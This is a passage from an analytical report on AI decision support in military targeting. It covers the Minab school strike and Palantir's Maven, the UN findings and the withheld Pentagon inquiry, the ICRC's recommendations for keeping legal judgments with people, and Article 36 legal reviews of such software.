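People are more careful in an exercise than in a war, and no exercise reproduces pressure from the White House. These differences mostly affect how many errors the staff catch. The answers to the trainers' questions would still have shown beforehand that users and supplier disagreed about what Maven did. A more serious difficulty is that Maven and its users keep changing, so someone has to repeat the exercise after major updates and staff rotations.

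### The checks Palantir added

The Los Angeles Times reports that, after the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to rule it out and point out inconsistencies that people may have missed. This description comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Palantir has not published how many obsolete targets the functions find or how often they raise false alarms.

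Palantir was able to add them within months, which suggests they were feasible all along, though perhaps nobody had ordered them. They also make the staff's old expectation partly correct, which creates another risk. Suppose analysts used to find half of the obsolete entries by hand, but stop looking because the software now does it. If the software finds 40 per cent, more errors will get through than before. The force therefore has to measure how well the software and the analysts perform together.

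The result also depends on which sources the new functions check. If they compare only documents already linked to the target database, they would miss another note like the one from 2019. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested that software cross-check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. That would probably have found this school, but it would be less useful for a clinic missing from public maps.

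### Old records, software or haste

Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", selected in advance from lists the United States has compiled over decades, and that analysts had overlooked the changes or failed to record them properly. AI might have helped, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials gave The New York Times a similar explanation in March. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that AI was not the main problem.

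The basic facts support much of this. The classification was wrong long before anyone entered the site into Maven, and a correct entry would have kept the school off the list. But both articles appeared in March, months before officials from the inquiry described overreliance on Maven. Albergotti's conclusion that humans were to blame also doesn't explain why those humans did not check. They may have thought a machine was doing it. Just Security says the software may have "laundered" the old error, making a doubtful entry look more reliable by presenting it as a recommendation in a modern system.

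The officials from the inquiry treated overreliance as one cause among several, but their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence on the database. They said that some staff had a mistaken belief about Maven, but no published account identifies a reviewer who skipped a particular check because of it. Establishing that would require interviews with the people who handled the Minab file. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but those interviews are not public.

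Haste is a better supported explanation, since two sources told CNN that commanders bypassed warnings to save time, but it does not explain everything either. The military had reviewed the building repeatedly since 2019, when no war was imminent, and had got it wrong each time. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image. Kaine's question about procedures is therefore relevant to the years before the war, and the demand for speed is relevant to the last few days before it.

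If the CNN account is right and commanders ignored messages about old intelligence, one more alert on Maven's screen might not have changed their decision. A stronger design would block a strike on any target whose evidence has passed a set age until someone re-examines the evidence, or until a named officer overrides the block and gives a reason. Commanders would object that this could hold back strikes on hundreds of valid targets at the start of a war. That objection has some force for a mobile launcher, but it is weaker for a fixed building like the school, which the military had been able to check for years.

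All these accounts leave details unexplained. One person told The Washington Post that the building was an approved target because it had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither description matches the naval facility in later reports. Perhaps the sources had seen different files, or one of them was wrong.

### The UN finding and the American response

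On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its conclusion that the United States had breached its duty of verification by not taking every feasible step to check what the building was. The mission considered this failure worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, American forces acted recklessly, aiming at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

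The mission also concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, not that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as the United States having "intentionally targeted a school building". A crew can deliberately aim at a building while believing it is something else, so this wording is easy to misread. The mission's finding of recklessness does not require that anyone knew children were inside.

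Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had also found a likely breach of the duty to verify. *Iran* described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security was more cautious about criminal liability, arguing that the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake from old database entries falls well short of that. It considered prosecution for dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, and command responsibility unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning.

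CNN's later report supports the mission's view, though perhaps only in part. Commanders who are told that many targets need re-vetting have reason to doubt the whole list, but they may still not know that one building has become a school. How much the commanders knew depends on what was in the messages and who read them.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said its own investigation was continuing. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. None of these replies addressed whether anyone had checked the building before the strike. Courts could use the mission's evidence, though the mission is not itself a court.

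### The unpublished inquiry

A preliminary military review found in early March that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Fox News reported that Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. According to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said the inquiry was nearing its end and was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school itself.

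Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October they said that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the 3 November congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing.

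Even within the military, Cohen's sources said, Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The DIA would normally also have reviewed all the intelligence behind such a strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it to. One American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but a source told CNN that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

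## The Red Cross proposals on keeping legal decisions with people

Some of the people who prepared the Minab strike expected Maven to check for outdated intelligence. On the ICRC's reading of the law, they could give software that task, but they and their commanders still had a duty to verify the target. Since 2024, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights have proposed measures to keep people able to carry out such duties.

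### The case for human legal decisions

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) combines a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, whose views are his own, with the organisation's observations. In those observations, the ICRC argues that the rules on attacks apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry them out, and that only people can comply with those rules or answer for breaking them. A person therefore has to decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, though software may inform those decisions.

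The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. On this view, a supplier who advertises "IHL-compliant" targeting software is promising something no software can deliver.

The Protocol's text clearly supports the claim about who bears the duties, but it is less clear about how those people must reach their conclusions. Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a force could argue that relying on a well-tested instrument sometimes meets that requirement. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check themselves. Holland Michel writes that it is heavily contested whether following the advice of a system with legal rules built into it can satisfy the law.

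In 2024 the ICRC thought that relying solely on one system's output was "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess the available information. In 2025 it went further and told users that they must not do so. The 2024 wording is probably the safer description of existing law, since the 2025 wording comes from a list of recommendations.

The case for human decisions is strongest on proportionality. In a blog post from August 2024, Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argue that AI does well at tasks with clear goals that translate into mathematics, such as choosing a weapon or positioning forces. The evaluations that IHL requires don't translate in this way. Engineers can count a system's errors in identifying tanks by checking its answers against the actual vehicles, but they have nothing comparable for checking a judgment that harm would be excessive.

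### A weapon in someone's hands

Holland Michel gives the example of software that reports, with high confidence, that a person is carrying a weapon. A commander who receives this report about a man on a road still has to settle several things before she may attack him.

- *The object.* It may only look like a weapon. In December 2008, decision-makers approved an airstrike on civilians in Gaza after mistaking their oxygen tanks for rockets.
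- *The man's status.* He may be a police officer or a hunter. If he is a civilian, she may attack him only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, and people carry weapons for other reasons.
- *His condition.* An enemy soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is not a lawful target, even if the software has correctly recognised him as a soldier.
- *The surroundings.* An attack on a lawful target may still cause excessive harm to people nearby.

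Raising the software's accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent would help with the first item only. The software can detect a shape because a camera can record it, but no camera can record a man's allegiance or his reasons for carrying a rifle. Designers therefore use measurable features as a stand-in, which Davison in 2023 called a technical proxy. Proxies can be badly wrong. Holland Michel cites SKYNET, an American system that used travel and phone records to estimate who belonged to al-Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of membership than many actual members, presumably because reporters visit the same places as members and talk to the same people.

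A designer can at least have the software label what it has found, such as "object resembling a rifle", rather than use the label "hostile", which suggests to the commander that someone has already answered the other questions involved in that judgment.

### What designers and commanders would do differently

The 2025 submission makes 16 non-binding recommendations, which the ICRC calls preliminary. They draw partly on the expert consultation behind the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, a joint project with the Geneva Academy. The table matches the practical measures, except legal review, to the three questions of who will use a system, for what, and under which legal duties.

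| Measure | Question | What changes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Screens that users can follow and challenge | Users | The designer shows which inputs produced an output, how much each counted and how old it is |
| Representative data | Application | The designer collects data on how civilians live and move in the area, as well as on enemy forces |
| Reducing bias | Application, legal duties | The designer looks for groups, such as disabled people, whom the system misjudges more often |
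| Realistic testing | All three | Testers include civilians, enemy deception and the way users actually behave |
| Re-testing | Application | A commander who wants a new use sends the system back to the testers first |
| Tools to protect civilians | Legal duties | The force orders software that tracks civilians or recognises protective emblems |
| Restricted use | Application | The commander asks whether the task suits such a system at all, and keeps to tested tasks |
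| No direct feed into autonomous weapons aimed at people | Application, legal duties | The designer leaves out the connection |
| Procedures and doctrine | Users, legal duties | Staff write rules for the particular risks of the system |
| Training | Users | Every user learns the system's weaknesses and practises resisting automation bias |
| All available sources | Legal duties | The commander compares the output with other intelligence before deciding |
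| Tactical patience | Users | Planners slow the process at chosen points |
| Contact with detainees | Legal duties | Staff who use software in detention still meet detainees in person |
| Reviews after use | All three | The unit studies how people responded to the output, and stops using a faulty system until someone has fixed it |

Zhou and Greipl urge particular caution with software that recommends actions or predicts what people will do. They also suggest limits on systems that continue learning after fielding, because these are especially unpredictable. Earlier test results also become less reliable for these systems, because the version in use is no longer the one that was tested.

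Assaad and Dorsey left open how large a change must be before someone examines a system again, and the ICRC's re-testing rule partly answers this. The ICRC wants new tests when the intended use changes, when a modification alters the system's function or effects, or when the system performs worse than expected in the field. It does not expressly mention new users, as at Barisha, or a faster pace, so planners should treat the users and the time they have as part of the "intended use".

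### One recommendation or several options

A designer could build a system that gives only its best recommendation. In the ICRC's example, the system identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank posing a threat, with 85 per cent confidence, and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. Holland Michel warns that combining several steps like this leaves the user with little to decide except whether to trust the system.

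The single percentage makes this worse. Suppose the software gives a 95 per cent probability that the vehicle is a tank and a 90 per cent probability that, if so, it poses a threat. Multiplying the two gives about 85 per cent, but so does multiplying 99 per cent by 86 per cent. The user should look again at the vehicle in one case and at what it is doing in the other, but she can't tell from the combined figure which case she is in.

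In The Hague, van Diggelen described the alternative of showing several actions with the arguments for and against each. The 2025 recommendations do not require this, but they do require that users can challenge an output, which is easier when they have something to compare it with. Holland Michel also reports that users lose their sense of the available options when software does the searching.

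For a suspected rocket launcher beside a farmhouse, such a display might read as follows.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now with artillery | The launcher is still there | Nobody has seen inside the house; the last image is 40 minutes old |
| Strike now with a smaller weapon | Less danger to the house | The launcher may survive |
| Send a drone first | Would show whether people are present | Takes 20 minutes; the launcher may leave |
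| Do not strike | No risk to the household | The launcher may fire |

The drone is the most important option because it is the only one that would produce new evidence. If a designer asked the software for its three best attacks, it would list three ways of hitting the same object. All three would assume that the object is a launcher, and nothing would prompt the user to question that. The software should therefore show the evidence for the identification separately, before any options.

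Showing several options doesn't remove the designer's influence, because the designer still chooses which to include and in what order. The options also take time to read. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a table of alternatives would have used up much of it. A crew in that position would do better with one or two raw facts, such as whether the aircraft is climbing, and rules agreed beforehand on what to do when the facts conflict.

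### How much explanation fits in the time available

In one recommendation, the ICRC asks designers both to avoid overwhelming users and to maximise transparency about how inputs lead to outputs, how the algorithms work, and how the system weighs its data. A designer who takes the request for maximum transparency literally will probably overwhelm users. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, an officer with 20 seconds would need all of that time to read 80 words, leaving none to think about them.

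Holland Michel describes the same difficulty without claiming to solve it. Detailed information about a system's uncertainties can overload people and worsen their decisions, but leaving it out can also lead to a bad decision. There are generally no accepted standards for presenting this information, and attempts to explain machine learning simply have tended to oversimplify it.

Designers can solve part of the problem by spreading the explanation over time. Users can learn in training how the system works and where it tends to fail. Planning staff, who have hours, can examine the data sources. The screen at the moment of decision then needs to show only what is unusual about the case, for example that two sources disagree.

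Even this is hard, because whether a limitation matters depends on the setting. An error of a few metres in a target's position may be harmless in open desert and disastrous in a city. In June 2015 an airstrike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software used to estimate civilian harm had predicted little, because it did not account for the explosives inside the factory exploding. An official said during the inquiry that anyone who knew what the building was should have realised the estimate could not be right.

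A one-sentence warning on the screen, "This estimate ignores explosives at the target", might have been more useful than a full account of the model. It would have helped less in Mosul in March 2017, where a strike set off a secondary explosion and 105 civilians died, because the analysts did not know that the building might contain explosives. At best, the warning would have prompted them to ask whether it did.

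### Slowing down on purpose

The ICRC wants armed forces to keep practising "tactical patience", the established military practice of waiting before using force, when they adopt AI, if necessary by deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning and decision-making. It cites US Army guidance from 2016 that treats tactical patience as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC had earlier argued that AI systems of this kind may need to work at human speed.

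Forces buy this software to work faster, and they can still do so if they pause for checks. Holland Michel cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. If the staff spent an extra hour on checks, the process would take 80 minutes, which is still 12 times faster than before.

A pause only helps if someone uses it to find something out. Planners should assign a task to each one, such as getting a recent image before a target joins the list, or having a second analyst argue that the target is civilian. The best time for a pause is when the plan is still easy to change in response to the answer.

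Some decisions can't wait, so a ship's crew facing a possible missile has to do most of its thinking beforehand, in exercises and in its rules for opening fire. The ICRC allows for such cases, since it asks armed forces only to "consider" how to maintain tactical patience. That wording is weak because many of the other measures depend on this one. Even with a well-designed screen, a user with no time can't challenge an output or compare sources.

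### Human bias and the promise of better compliance

People are slow and biased too. They get tired and angry, and they see what they expect to see, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Some supporters of decision support hope that it will correct these weaknesses. Holland Michel adds that people tend to dismiss the chance of an error after a long run of correct outputs, even when they know the error rate. After a single mistake by the system, they may ignore it altogether. Training has only a limited effect on some deeply rooted biases.

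The ICRC's main reply is that people bear the legal responsibility and cannot transfer it to a machine. That is a good answer to who must account for a death, but it doesn't show that human decisions lead to fewer deaths. A better answer is that a biased reviewer can still catch a machine's errors if their biases differ. Suppose software wrongly marks 100 civilians as fighters. A reviewer with separate evidence might reject 70 of them. One with the same bias as the software against young men from a certain district might reject only 10. The force should therefore choose reviewers and evidence carefully, and measure what the reviewers add. If they add nothing to a narrow task such as recognising tanks, the force should move them to tasks that the software can't do.

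The ICRC largely agrees that AI may improve compliance. It suggests using AI to gather public information on where civilians are in a city, or to help choose the weapon that endangers them least. Its position may even imply a duty to use such tools. If verification requires the most effective means reasonably available, as Quéguiner argues, a force that has reliable software for finding civilians would need a good reason not to use it.

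So far this is mostly a possibility. Zhou and Greipl say that tools built specifically to protect civilians are largely missing, and they doubt that militaries are investing enough in the data such tools would need. They also point out that software cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy and may apply it faster and more widely.

The rules for using such tools should also depend on what the tools report. Holland Michel imagines a policy that requires senior approval when software detects a possible civilian, but gives no guidance if another source reports, with more confidence, that nobody is there. A false alarm usually only causes a delay, but civilians the software misses may be killed. A sensible rule would therefore delay an attack after a warning until someone has investigated, and would never treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack.

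### Whether anyone can still judge independently

The ICRC wants users to apply "sufficient independent scrutiny" to a system's output. A sceptic could reply that users can no longer scrutinise it independently. By the time an officer looks at a target, software may have ranked it, selected the images and summarised the reports, so even her doubts depend on the information the software selected.

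The ICRC proposes comparing the output with other sources. That works only if the force still has other sources, and Maven has already replaced several older data systems. A commander can't create an independent source on the day of an attack, so whoever buys the software has to keep one running. Commanders have always depended on their staff too, but a commander can ask a staff officer why he believes something, and the officer shares responsibility for the answer.

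Complete independence is therefore unrealistic, but a force can set a more modest standard, which is whether a given user could detect a wrong output with the evidence and time she has. Trainers can test this by planting errors and using Wolf's detection rate.

Another objection is that people must make the judgement but can make it earlier. If lawyers and commanders have spent weeks defining who counts as a fighter and what evidence is enough, a brief check before the attack may only apply a decision they have already made carefully. Wolf's division of verification into stages partly supports this.

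The ICRC partly accepts this too, and addresses many of its recommendations to developers. It would let people set limits on autonomous weapons in advance, provided that the weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, for a restricted time, in a restricted area and with no civilians present. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

A tank remains a military object from one week to the next, so a decision to treat tanks as targets stays valid. But a building can become a school, and a fighter can surrender in seconds. This suggests that planners can settle the class of targets and the standard of evidence months ahead, but someone close to the attack has to check the facts that may have changed since. Designers can make that check easier by listing those facts beside each target, with the date a person last confirmed them.

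## Legal review before fielding under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, unlike the ICRC's recommendations, legally binds the more than 170 states that have joined the treaty. When one of these states studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase covers a decision support system, which carries no weapon.

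### What states must do, and when

While drafting the Protocol in the 1970s, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The idea found little support, so each state reviews its own, as the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains what the duty involves at each stage:

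- *Study.* The duty begins when a state examines an idea, or pays a company or university to do so. A light review is enough. Police software becomes subject to review once the state sees a military use for it.
- *Development.* The review usually becomes more intensive.
- *Acquisition.* The buyer must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval. It may combine the product with weapons or tactics that the seller never considered.
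- *Adoption.* The state reviews the system again before it enters service. This can be quick if the earlier reviews were thorough.

Either a standing committee or a single official with the right expertise can conduct the review. Reviewers judge the system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They apply all the international law that binds the state, so software that rates most of a territory's residents from their phone data would raise questions about privacy under human rights law as well as IHL.

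The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that legal reviews are the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare. Buchan counts both among the states that carry out reviews, but an article in the legal journal JUSTICE claims that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted review procedures. Israel did not describe a review in its 2016 statement, so the statement doesn't show which account is correct.

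A 2019 count cited by Buchan found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. This weakens the argument that Article 36 has become customary law and suggests that most parties to the treaty are breaking a rule they accepted.

Another possible legal basis for review is Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state which fields an AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This argument suits a DSS well because Common Article 1 is not limited to weapons or to the period before fielding. Buchan agrees that it requires a review before fielding, but he considers it narrower than Article 36 in other respects, since it covers only IHL and does not require a review during study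 or development. A reluctant state could also more easily argue that it took some other reasonable step instead.

### Whether a DSS is a "means of warfare"

On the narrowest reading, only things that injure or destroy need a review. A US Army regulation from 1979 limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and those components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", and the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland went slightly further in 2017, saying that anyone reviewing a missile must consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. A program on an analyst's computer would fall outside both descriptions.

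This narrow reading has some merit, but it makes the word "means" almost redundant, even though the Protocol lists it separately from "weapon". It would also exempt a system that chooses every target, provided that someone passes its choices on. In its favour, lawyers long treated "means" of warfare as more or less another word for weapons, a reviewer can apply the test quickly, and the duties in an attack still bind the people who use the software.

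Buchan uses a 2003 definition under which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He combines it with the view that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Under this approach, software for navigation or mapping terrain is exempt, but Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. The word "direct" is difficult to apply. A fuel shortage can stop an air campaign, so fuel planning arguably affects offensive capability more than any image software does. Buchan's examples suggest that equipment counts as a means of warfare if it helps to find or choose targets, regardless of how large its effect is.

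In Klonowska's *Article 36* (2020), the case for including a DSS is that it can play a critical part in the long chain of human and machine decisions that leads to an attack. After analysing how states define the treaty's terms, she proposes reviewing anything that meets four criteria together:

1. It poses a challenge to the application of IHL.
2. It is integral to military decision-making.
3. It has a significant impact on military operations.
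4. It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

These criteria exclude much office software, but someone has to examine a program fairly closely to know whether it poses a challenge to IHL, which is partly the review's purpose. Requiring all four could exclude a program that only estimates civilian deaths, because its owner could call it protective rather than offensive. Buchan's approach would include such a program because its output informs targeting, and an error in it can lead to an unlawful attack.

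Buchan reads Klonowska as concluding that decision support systems are at least *methods* of warfare, meaning the general ways in which a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing. Germany's definition of methods includes planning, concepts and doctrines, and Britain's includes military doctrine. On this view, reviewers could examine the practice of attacking targets from software-generated lists, whatever they thought of the software itself.

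Goussac and Liivoja fear that too much attention to definitions makes reviews less useful. They favour the approach of Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel who has chaired expert meetings on the subject. The reviewer looks at what a system does, asks whether international law regulates any of those functions, and checks that the system can comply. The table extends each approach to three tools.

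| Tool | Narrow reading | Buchan | Klonowska | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner that schedules fuel and convoys | No review | No review | Probably none, since it contributes little to attacks | A short review if it sends convoys through towns, because of the duty of constant care |
| Image classifier that marks vehicles | None, unless it is part of a weapon | Review if its marks inform targeting, none if it maps terrain | Review once targeting staff depend on it | Review of its role in verification |
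| Target recommender | None while a person passes on its proposals | Review | Review | Full review, including precautions and proportionality |

Classifiers are difficult to assess because the same code can require a review in one office but not in another. Maven began as a classifier and later became closer to a target recommender. A state therefore can't decide whether Article 36 applies until it has specified who will use the output and for what purpose.

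For target recommenders, the wider reading is more convincing because it gives the word "means" some effect and matches what the software does. A planner can also avoid much of the argument by ordering a review whenever a system's output could influence who or what the force attacks, since the treaty does not prevent a state from reviewing more than it must.

### What a reviewer needs from designers and users

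In 2023 a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that reviews should consider a system's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. A DSS affects people only through its users, so its reviewer needs to know about them too. A useful file would contain at least:

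- *Intended application*, for example marking military trucks for an analyst to check.
- *Expected users*, including who can reject an output and how many each person handles in a shift.
- *Environment*, including terrain, civilians and enemy deception. Buchan mentions altering a school bus so that software takes it for a military vehicle.
- *Error rates*, with separate figures for missed objects and false marks in each setting.
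- *Training*, both the data the model learned from and the courses its users take.
- *Limits on use*, meaning the conditions in which designers have not tested the system or know that it performs badly.

Good test results can mislead even an attentive reviewer. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a model distinguishes civilians from fighters, its success may be "more luck than judgement" and may not last in a new setting. He would set strict conditions on its use, such as confining it to stable and predictable environments, and would keep it out of service if no condition were adequate.

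Suppliers hold much of this information. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical experts among the obstacles to getting it. The buyer can best overcome these obstacles before it signs the contract, when it can make access to test data a condition of payment. Sometimes the information may not exist. Assaad and Dorsey complain that developers build and field such systems without the engineering discipline that armed forces apply to conventional weapons. That discipline normally produces the records a reviewer reads.

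The reviewer's conclusions also have to reach the people who use the system. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires the official accountable for an AI technology to document and accept its risks and limitations, and to communicate them before handing responsibility to the next official. This would help when a system moves from the buyers to the armed forces, because such knowledge is easily lost in the handover.

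Conditions are useful only if someone can tell whether they are met, which an officer could not do with an instruction to "take care in cities". Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but badly otherwise. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. For an image classifier, the checklist might be "open desert, daylight, images less than six hours old, and a second source before any attack".

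### How a review of the software alone can miss unlawful use

Suppose a force buys a target recommender whose written procedure requires an analyst to investigate each proposal. The software performs well in tests, the procedure is lawful, and the reviewer approves both. But the force's war plan calls for 200 targets a day, and its four analysts each work ten hours, which leaves 12 minutes per target.

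If a proper investigation takes an hour, four analysts can handle 40 targets a day, and 200 targets a day would require 20 analysts. A reviewer could calculate this from the war plan and the staffing table, but not from the code, test results and written procedure, so Lavender might have passed a review.

A state might argue that hurried approval is misuse, which Article 36 does not require it to foresee. This argument is reasonable if an undisciplined unit ignores its orders, but it is hard to accept if the force's own plans leave analysts no time to follow the procedure, because hurried approval is then the expected use.

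Another objection is that proportionality and feasible precautions depend on the circumstances of each attack, which commanders know and reviewers don't. Buchan accepts this, but he wants reviewers to consider whether a system makes those duties harder to fulfil. His example is Where's Daddy?, whose purpose was to find people at home, where an attack is likely to endanger their families and neighbours. He thinks reviewers would have to warn commanders of the risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before every attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

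Commanders already have most of these duties under Article 57, so a commander in a hurry might skip the warning. The warning would still make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had foreseen the danger. A stricter condition would require the software to withhold a location until someone had recorded who else was in the house.

The law does not specify how much human checking is enough, so even a reviewer with all the facts would have to decide. Goussac and Liivoja describe legal review as a procedure for applying existing rules, which cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require. Two states could review the same recommender in good faith, and one could accept ten minutes of checking per target while the other required an hour.

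### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and suppliers may update a DSS every few weeks. Buchan thinks a state needs to repeat its review only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require another review. British policy, as published in 2016, is stricter and requires a further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability". According to the ICRC, Belgium reviews a weapon again when a modification alters its function.

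The amount of code changed is a poor guide to whether an update is material. Suppose testers show a classifier 900 military trucks and 100 ambulances, and it correctly identifies 90 per cent of each, or 900 images in total. After retraining, it recognises 864 trucks but only 60 ambulances. The total has risen to 924, so the supplier can truthfully call the update an improvement. But the classifier now misses 40 ambulances instead of 10, and the law specially protects medical vehicles. The software's function hasn't changed, and a reviewer who looked only at the overall score would approve the update.

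In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Copeland divides legal review into three stages. Lawyers first inform the designers of the state's obligations, then determine whether the finished system is lawful, and then monitor whether it remains lawful while forces use it. He wrote this for autonomous weapons, but it may suit decision support systems even better. If a lawyer tells designers at the start that users must be able to judge how old the evidence is, the designers may not have to redesign the screens later.

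Australia's 2024 guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, while Buchan denies that the law requires continuous review. The two positions are not far apart in practice if the force monitors a system continuously and calls the lawyers back only when something specified in advance happens. For a DSS, the first review could list these triggers:

- a new task or type of target
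- a new group of users, or less time for each decision
- a new area of operations, or an enemy that has learned to deceive the system
- a retrained or replaced model that performs worse on any protected category
- the loss of a source that users relied on for cross-checking
- a changed rating threshold
- a connection to a weapon
- a change in the state's legal obligations.

Engineers can monitor the model and its connections automatically, but commanders have to report changes in users and tempo because these don't appear in any software log.

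Militaries have some experience with this problem from cyber operations. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), explain that forces often build a cyber tool for one target and may modify it during hostilities, too quickly for a ministry's formal review. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't change the tool's operational effects. Germany reviews cyber tools less formally, alongside operational planning, and combines these reviews with the precautions required before an attack. Vestner and Borgesano think this kind of operational legal review could be useful for AI.

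One clear advantage is that the lawyer sees the actual users, target and deadline. But Buchan doubts that advisers in the field have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to the engineers who do. The comparison with cyber tools also fails in an important respect, because a DSS may contribute to thousands of attacks, and a fault that affects one proposal in ten is very hard to see from any single plan.

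Operational review therefore works better as a second check than as a replacement. A central team with engineers can test the system and set the conditions for its use, and the legal adviser in the field can check whether a particular operation meets them. At an expert meeting in Sydney in 2023, participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which a system had been reviewed, so that the advisers could tell whether a new situation needed another review or only ordinary legal advice.

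### What is known about state practice

Buchan and Klonowska cite several published national positions. Few of them are recent.

| Date | State | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | United Kingdom | Reviews again after any change in use or capability; counts doctrine as a method |
| 2016 | Germany | Counts planning, concepts and doctrines as methods |
| 2016 | Denmark | Reviews all weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems |
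| 2017 | Netherlands and Switzerland | Include a sensor that is a critical part of a missile system |
| 2024 | Australia | Reviews autonomous weapons throughout their life |

None of the quoted passages mentions decision support by name. The German and British definitions of methods seem broad enough to cover attacks based on a recommender's output, but that is an inference from their wording.

Australia publishes a good deal, but its more recent documents leave it unclear whether a DSS must be reviewed. The 2025 policy requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity about AI "in a weapon system", including on whether it needs an Article 36 review. A DSS falls only under the policy's general requirement to consider legal obligations throughout a technology's life. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the Australian Government said that it reviews new weapons, means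 and methods "including where enabled by AI". A target recommender could qualify as a means, though neither document confirms this.

Governments have begun to compare their review procedures. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in April 2024, according to a summary in *Weapons* (2024). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts met in Geneva in March 2025 and presented their national practice, including on AI-enabled capabilities. Both meetings were mainly about autonomous weapons. In April 2026 the ICRC convened an exchange in Kyiv that expressly covered AI decision support and systems that are constantly modified, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from HLS PILAC, a Harvard research programme. The programme's research director, Dustin Lewis, urged participants to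 spell out, for each legal duty, how people keep enough control of their own reasoning when they use AI.

States usually keep their reviews confidential for national security reasons. Buchan considers this legitimate, but it also makes people doubt that the reviews are rigorous or happen at all. Public sources don't show whether anyone reviewed Maven, Lavender or Gospel before fielding, or under what conditions they would have passed.

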